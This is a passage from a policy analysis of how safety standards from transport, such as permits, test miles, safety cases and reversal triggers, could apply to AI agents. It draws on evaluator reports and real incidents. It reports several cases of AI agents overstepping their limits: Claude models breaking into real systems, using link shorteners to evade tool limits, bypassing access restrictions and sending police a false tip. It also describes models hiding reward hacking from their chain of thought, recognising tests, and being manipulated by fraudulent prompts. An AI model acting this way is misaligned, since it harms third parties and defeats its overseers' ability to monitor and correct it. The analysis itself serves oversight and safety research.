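The environment named in the certificate serves as an operational design domain. The certificate also names the model, prompts and tools, which makes it narrower than a California robotaxi permit, which stays valid when the driving software changes. Developers may edit a prompt several times a day, so an issuer would have to decide which changes are small enough to ignore. The EU, California, Singapore and the White House accord do not provide for such certificates.

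### Tests, risk reports and safety cases

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing what they tested. Anthropic's (2025) card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers tests for dangerous capabilities and for "reward hacking", in which a model games the measure of success without doing the task properly. It also covers safety when the models operate a computer or write code. Outsiders sometimes also test a model before release, as the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

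In these tests, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which would make good behaviour weaker evidence of how it will behave in service. Simulated landings do not have this weakness, because wind behaves the same whether or not engineers are testing. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the evaluator Apollo Research, notes that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that awareness of being evaluated affects how models behave.

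The closest published equivalent to a safety case is a risk report. In its first risk report, a pilot, Anthropic (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant "sabotage risk", meaning the risk that a model's own actions contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The company supported this claim with tests of whether models could carry out hidden harmful tasks or deliberately underperform. It excluded intentional misuse by people. This standard of no "significant" risk is about as hard to check as California's "unreasonable risk" standard for cars.

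Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 and published its opinion of the company's argument and of what had been removed from the public version. This gives readers a check on the redactions, which they lack when a robotaxi company's safety case stays in a regulator's files.

Waiting until release to ask for evidence is also late, because companies use new models internally first. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risks from agents working inside the companies. They gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chain of thought", the text a model writes while working through a problem. METR concluded that it would be very difficult for those models to disable or fool the systems monitoring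 them. The finding covers only the models of early 2026, and each new generation needs its own assessment.

### How freely agents run in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed account of agents in use. The company's researchers studied Claude Code, its coding agent, and about a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. They measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted.

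The median length of these stretches was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It rose steadily across Anthropic's model releases, so the researchers think growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of the increase.

By default, a Claude Code user had to approve each action. New users switched to fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of stretches of work versus 5% for newer users. The researchers take these patterns as a sign that people move from approving every step to watching and intervening.

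Removing a robotaxi's safety driver requires a permit and tens of thousands of test miles. A Claude Code user could make a comparable change by turning on automatic approval in the settings, without showing anyone evidence that the agent was ready. Automatic approval does not necessarily make the work unattended, because the user may still be watching, but the data do not show whether anyone was.

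Most actions by customers' agents were low-risk. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent taking 500 actions a day would take an average of four irreversible ones. The share of actions with some human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

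Claude itself classified the actions. Anthropic checked the classifications and found that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares of actions with human involvement are probably lower. The researchers could not see whether a customer reviewed the work later, or whether an action that looked dangerous was only a test. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are comparatively easy to find and undo.

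The researchers argue that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. They cite METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Although this is good evidence of ability, it doesn't support unattended use well, since a system that fails half the time on such tasks needs somebody to catch the failures. Anthropic's own employees intervened less often as the agent improved, from 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. But people may also intervene less because they become less watchful, a weakness this measure shares with California's counts of takeovers by safety drivers.

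Anthropic would prefer governments to ask whether people can monitor an agent and step in effectively. It advises against requiring human approval of every action, which it thinks would slow work without necessarily making it safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but a person who approves hundreds of harmless steps may well stop reading them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

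In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators deep access and the freedom to publish, but the details took longer to work out. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies sought significant control over publication because they feared that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. One source told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can be what a reader needs to judge the risk.

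On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms differ considerably.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
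| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Public reports, including the limits on the work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Transluce controls the report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce may report what OpenAI refused. A board committee at the OpenAI Foundation will receive the unredacted findings. The published terms do not let Transluce delay a release, whereas the assessor of Copenhagen's Cityring metro could withhold the acceptance the line needed to open.

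Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the programme fell short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

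A right to publish is less useful if the evidence has to stay secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but they cannot check the reasoning.

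Evaluators also need funding. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing costs and equipment. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it is less independent of the industry than a nonprofit is. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund this work and no standard for what evaluators should see or report.

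### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic restricted its own agents in October 2026, after a series of incidents that began to emerge that summer. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real.

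The company had found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. While preparing records for METR in August, its staff noticed a batch the search had missed, which led them to a fourth. They then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Preparing records for an outside investigator had therefore improved the evidence before METR reported anything.

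On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of less severe behaviour. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

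On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police web page. Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description nearby, though the page contained no description. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to police.

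Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not forbidden filling in forms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which draws on the company's report and press coverage, Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

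Reporting law would probably not have shortened the delay. Under California's frontier AI law, loss of control of a model must be reported only if it causes death or injury. The police had the message all along, but nothing in it showed that a machine had written it. Only Anthropic had the transcript, so the report depended on how closely the company examined its own records.

Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. It thought that, in the case of the false tip, Claude had instead only been producing example content. The company judged the real-world impact minimal, briefed the White House and notified the agencies. It also began changing its training and moved some tests offline.

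Anthropic's strongest measure was to turn off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". The suspension does not take customers' agents offline. No regulator ordered it, and Anthropic will decide when to end it.

The company has not given a figure for "reliably". In staff tests, its new tools blocked every case in the report, but the company already knew about those cases. As with Waymo and closed freeway lanes, showing a miss rate below 1% would take about 300 new, independent cases without a miss. Someone would also have to find or devise those cases, including harmful uses of ordinary web forms that nobody has yet thought to forbid.

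## Which of these standards could be applied to AI agents

Test miles, failure calculations and crash records tell a regulator most when seven conditions hold:

- The machine works within a bounded domain, such as a fenced track or part of a city.
- It has a safe way to stop.
- Somebody can count its exposure, in miles, hours or landings.
- It stays the same between one approval and the next.
- Its failures are independent of one another.
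- It cannot tell a test from real use.
- An authority can halt it.

No transport industry meets all seven. Aircraft can't stop in flight, robotaxi software changes every few weeks, and seven Waymo cars made the same mistake at the same closed lanes. Where an industry falls short, regulators need other evidence, such as backup systems or an audit of the company.

The number of conditions an AI agent meets depends mostly on what it can do. A narrow agent has one job and a few tools, and its operator can undo most of its mistakes. A general agent might have a web browser, an email account and a company's source code, and might take on tasks that nobody listed in advance.

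### Boundaries and safe stops

An agent's domain is mainly a set of permissions: which records it may read, which tools it may use and how much it may spend. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) includes both institutional rules and physical limits in the domain. For example, a robot might be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy could bar it from doing so at certain hours. In the proposed design, a separate layer blocks any part of a plan that falls outside the domain, and leaving the domain triggers a minimal risk condition.

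Ordinary software can enforce limits on a narrow agent, much as a train protection system can override the system that drives the train. For example, engineers can fully specify and test a $100 spending limit. Permissions restrict a general agent much less tightly, because the same permission to fill in web forms lets it subscribe to a newsletter or submit a false tip about a murder.

Stopping is often easier for software than for a car, but it can leave work half done. An agent that stops while moving customer records to a new database may leave some records in the old database and some in the new one. Designers can prevent this by making the change take effect only when it is complete, but they cannot recall an email the agent has already sent.

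Refusing to act can also be unsafe. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) compared the behaviour of a language model controlling a car with a safety argument for that use. Average response times were tolerable in some configurations, but the slowest responses and the model's refusals remained barriers to safe use.

The agent also has to recognise when it needs help. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that a machine facing something it was not trained for should enter a "safe holding pattern" and call a person. Koopman's *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* lists three ways this can fail: the machine doesn't call, it can't stay safe while it waits, or the person gives bad advice.

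*Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, when a robotaxi asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly said no, so the car drove past the stopped bus. An AI agent that asks for approval before a risky action depends on a person in the same way, and that person may see only what the agent shows them.

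### Counting actions and tracking versions

Software can log every action an agent takes, so counting exposure should be easier than for cars. But actions differ far more than miles do, and reading a file and deleting a database each count as one action. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its customers' agents, a million actions include only 8,000 irreversible ones. If none of those 8,000 were serious errors, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors would be about one per 2,700 irreversible actions.

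An AI agent's errors can be harder to count than its actions. A wrong figure in a report may go unnoticed for months, whereas a car crash leaves damage. Little safety information about agents is public, either. According to Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, an MIT index of 30 leading agents lists 25 with no disclosed internal safety evaluations and 23 with no third-party testing. The developers of some of those 25 may have run evaluations without disclosing them.

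Any record also belongs to a particular version of an agent. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that developers should report the model, configuration and scaffold (the software that supplies the model's instructions and tools) they tested. In the paper's tests, the same scaffold raised one model to the top score on a measure but left another model's score unchanged. A regulator therefore can't assume a safeguard that works with one model will work with its successor.

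Developers also release new versions quickly. Aerospace America's *Scaling autonomy* warns that engineers can now produce software faster than they can justify confidence in it. Operators of digital agents can test a new version by rerunning thousands of stored tasks overnight, while a car company needs weeks of driving.

A system's environment can change even when its software does not. In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit an articulated bus because its model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. Similarly, an agent may start giving wrong answers after approval because its company has changed a policy.

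### Failures that come together

*Open questions in physical AI safety* points out that robots sharing the same model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can all fail in the same way at the same moment. The same applies to copies of a digital agent. If one copy misreads a new rule about sale items, the others probably will too, and together they could make 1,000 wrong decisions in a morning.

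A company might hope to catch such mistakes by having agents check one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested this with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both targets. The study compared a single agent with a team of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers.

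With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap with the same model was only 3 points. A regulator who had tested only the single agent, or tested the team only on news, would have had no warning of the sepsis result.

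Srinivasan and colleagues attributed much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice the harm or try to fix it, and these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker in the news task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions mentioned safety. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent authority over the whole program's safety and have the manager write a safety specification.

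These tasks forced the agents to choose between safety and cost, so the scores indicate which goal they favoured and do not measure an accident rate. The scores still support treating a team of agents as a new system that needs its own approval, even if every agent in it is already approved.

### Agents that recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one of each, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best. The benchmark doesn't show whether models spot tests without being asked, or whether they change their behaviour when they do.

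Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which altering a model's awareness of testing changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. It cites another in which adding or removing written statements of awareness had at most a small effect on answers. One outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

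Evaluators also read a model's chain of thought, but training can make it less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examined a small training run, separate from its production models, that put pressure on the chain of thought. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Signs of reward hacking rose by 26% in the model's solutions, while words related to it fell by 61% in the chain of thought. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

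If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, an observer who read only its reasoning would have seen the number fall from about 89 to 80. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping pressure that leads a model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning out of training. A regulator should therefore ask how a company trained its model before accepting clean reasoning as evidence.

One way to keep an agent from recognizing that it is being tested is to test it on real work. If the agent proposes actions and separate software decides whether to carry them out, the agent need not know which proposals will take effect. This works for tasks that end in a single decision, but it is harder to arrange for an agent that spends days acting on the results of its earlier actions.

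### Who could halt an agent

A business can stop its own agent quickly by cancelling the agent's access to its systems. A developer can also switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but doing so could stop refund desks, hospital paperwork and software maintenance all at once. Missy Cummings recalls in *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (Physics Today, 2026) that Waymo cars waiting for remote operators gridlocked traffic during the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco. An authority therefore needs a way to stop one use of a model without stopping all of them.

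Nobody can recall every copy of a model whose weights are available to download. An authority could still order businesses to stop using the model if it knew which businesses they were. The European Commission can require a model's developer to withdraw it, but that power does not extend to businesses that run copies.

### The arguments for and against borrowing

In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot and senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argued for applying such standards to AI more broadly. She wrote that driving software and language models both make statistical guesses based on their training data, and that neither can judge whether a guess is good enough when information is missing. She called on regulators to define operating boundaries for systems that use AI and to issue permits based on those boundaries.

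The strongest case is for applying the same burden of proof to AI agents, because this does not require the technologies to be alike. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal that AI developers, like nuclear operators, should have to show that certain risks are below thresholds set in advance. The party with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is unclear, as aircraft makers did at EASA over flying with one pilot awake. An AI company, by contrast, can usually release an agent unless somebody shows that it is dangerous.

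Lawmakers might also borrow rules on liability. The European think tank interface looks to British law on automated vehicles for ways to decide who is responsible when an agent causes harm that neither its developer nor its user intended or foresaw.

Cummings also gives a reason to doubt that permits would be enough. She notes in Physics Today that a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and she strongly opposes using one to control weapons or nuclear reactors. AFCEA's *Industry and Academia Emphasize Vital Role of T&E* reports that she told a panel she opposed putting generative AI in any safety-critical system, especially if no government body could evaluate it.

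Automatic landings vary, as an AI agent's output does, so variation alone doesn't rule out applying the same standard to agents. But engineers have good models of the wind, while nobody has a good model of all the requests a general agent will receive, including those from people trying to make it fail.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) is probably the best case against simply transferring these standards to AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, safety and law researchers at the University of York, support using safety cases for AI, but they object that AI researchers have mostly borrowed the document without the engineering behind it. A typical AI safety case is written after development and argues that tests found no dangerous behaviour. They point out that an aircraft is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, "not because when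 planes are tested they do not crash".

Feakins and colleagues argue that the success of safety cases in other fields gives no reason to expect success with AI unless developers also adopt hazard analysis and risk management over a system's whole life. This criticism applies most strongly to general agents, because developers cannot yet trace most of a model's behaviour to particular training decisions and so have to rely heavily on tests. An operator of a narrow agent can instead put much of the protection in ordinary software around the model, where the usual engineering methods work.

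R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* objects to demanding so much evidence beforehand and argues that real-world results should guide policy rather than speculative fears. Waymo's record is a good example of such results, but the company built it through a series of permits and chose to publish its mileage. A policy based on results needs small first steps and honest reporting, and it is a poor way to learn about harms too severe to risk even once.

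### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online retailer receives 50,000 refund requests a day and wants an AI agent to decide them unattended. All figures in this example are illustrative.

**Domain.** The agent may refund up to $100 on orders placed in one country in the past 60 days. Each order can be refunded only once, and only to the card that paid for it. The agent can read the order and the customer's messages but not the customer's address or anyone else's records. The payment software enforces these limits, and the agent cannot change them. Staff handle everything else.

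A safe-stop standard could apply to an agent that issues refunds for an online retailer. When the agent is unsure or loses its connection, it would pay nothing, save the request and pass it to a person. The payment software would check whether the order had already been refunded, so a restart could not pay the customer twice. The retailer would also need enough staff to cover a halt. If 50,000 requests arrive each day and staff can handle 5,000, a one-day halt leaves 45,000 customers waiting. The delay matters because EU law normally gives a retailer 14 days to refund a cancelled online purchase.

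**Stages.** A serious error here means a payment or refusal that is wrong by more than $50, or any disclosure of another person's data.

| Stage | What the agent does | What staff do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposes a decision on live requests | Decide each request without seeing the proposal | 10,000 proposals, no serious error |
| 2 | Decides 500 requests a day | Check every decision the next day | 10,000 decisions, no serious error |
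| 3 | Decides 5,000 a day | Check 500 at random | 30,000 checks, no serious error |
| 4 | Decides 50,000 a day | Check 500 at random | None |

In the first stage, staff make decisions without seeing the agent's proposals, because people who see a proposal tend to agree with it. The agent cannot tell that its proposals are not used, so this stage also avoids most of the problem of agents recognizing when they are being tested.

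By the rule of three, the serious error rate could still be as high as 0.03% after 10,000 supervised actions without a serious error. At 50,000 actions a day, that would be 15 serious errors a day. If each is an overpayment of at most $100, the retailer would lose up to $1,500 a day, which it may well accept. The third stage lowers the upper bound to 0.01%, or five serious errors a day.

The same bound would be unacceptable if each error revealed somebody's home address. To show that this happened less than once a year, the retailer would need about 55 million actions without a disclosure, which would take three years at full volume. Keeping addresses away from the agent is far better, because the claim then rests on access controls instead of the model's behaviour.

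Fraudsters can also raise the error rate within hours. If somebody finds a message that persuades the agent to refund goods nobody returned, and posts it online, thousands of people may copy it. Testing the agent on ten thousand ordinary requests would not reveal this risk. The payment software should therefore stop all refunds if the total for any hour exceeds twice the usual amount.

**Re-approval.** After any change to its model, instructions or tools, the agent must replay 30,000 recent requests for which staff have already settled the right answer. This includes small changes of wording, which can alter a model's answers. An agent with a new model must also repeat the second stage, and one given a higher payment limit, a new country or a new refund policy must return to the first stage. A recorded customer cannot answer a question that only the new version would ask, just as a recorded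 cyclist cannot react to a car.

**Reversal triggers.** The retailer sets these before launch.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Any disclosure of another person's data | Halt the agent until engineers find the cause |
| Refunds in an hour reach twice the usual total | Stop payments automatically |
| Three serious errors among the day's 500 checks | Return to the second stage |
| An error recurs after the retailer has declared it fixed | Staff approve all requests of that kind |

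An agent with an error rate of 0.03% would reach three errors in a day's checks about once in five years. If the rate were 1%, or 500 serious errors a day, the checks would have an 88% chance of finding three on the first day. But if the rate rose to only 0.1%, or 50 errors a day, the chance on any given day would be about 1.4%, so the retailer should also add up the errors found over several weeks. It can't rely on complaints to reveal the errors that the checks miss, since customers report missing refunds much more often than overly generous ones.

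No regulator licenses AI agents that issue refunds. The retailer's card payment processor could act as the outside authority, because it can refuse to process refunds. It could demand the stage results before raising the daily limit.

### What carries over

| Standard | Narrow agent, mostly reversible actions | General agent, wide access |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical risk target | Carries over, per action | Fails as a single figure, because the actions are too different |
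| Hazard analysis | Carries over | Carries over with changes, tool by tool and for combinations of tools |
| Calculated failure rate | Carries over with changes: covers the surrounding equipment, not the model | Fails for the model |
| Simulation and controlled tests | Carry over with changes: use real requests | Carry over with changes for ability, but fail as proof of good behaviour |
| Safety case | Carries over | Carries over with changes: must cover training and internal use |
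| Audit of the company | Carries over | Carries over |
| Supervised running | Carries over, with blind decisions | Carries over with changes: separate stages for each kind of task |
| Record of unattended service | Carries over with changes: random checks for hidden errors | Carries over with changes for common errors, but fails for rare catastrophes |
| Re-approval after changes | Carries over with changes: every version needs a replay | Carries over with changes: a new tool or team also counts |
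| Reversal triggers | Carry over | Carry over with changes: need a way to halt one use at a time |

A narrow agent still needs strong evidence if its actions are irreversible. For example, an agent that only approves drug doses could kill people with a serious error rate of 0.03%, so it would need evidence closer to what regulators require for a medical device.

A general agent could get permission for unattended work one kind of task at a time, as a robotaxi company adds areas to its permit. It might issue refunds unattended while a person still approves every email to a supplier. But permission to do two tasks separately should not count as permission to combine them. If an agent reads incoming email and issues refunds, a fraudulent email can lead it to issue a refund, so the operator would have to test the two tasks together before letting the agent do both unattended.
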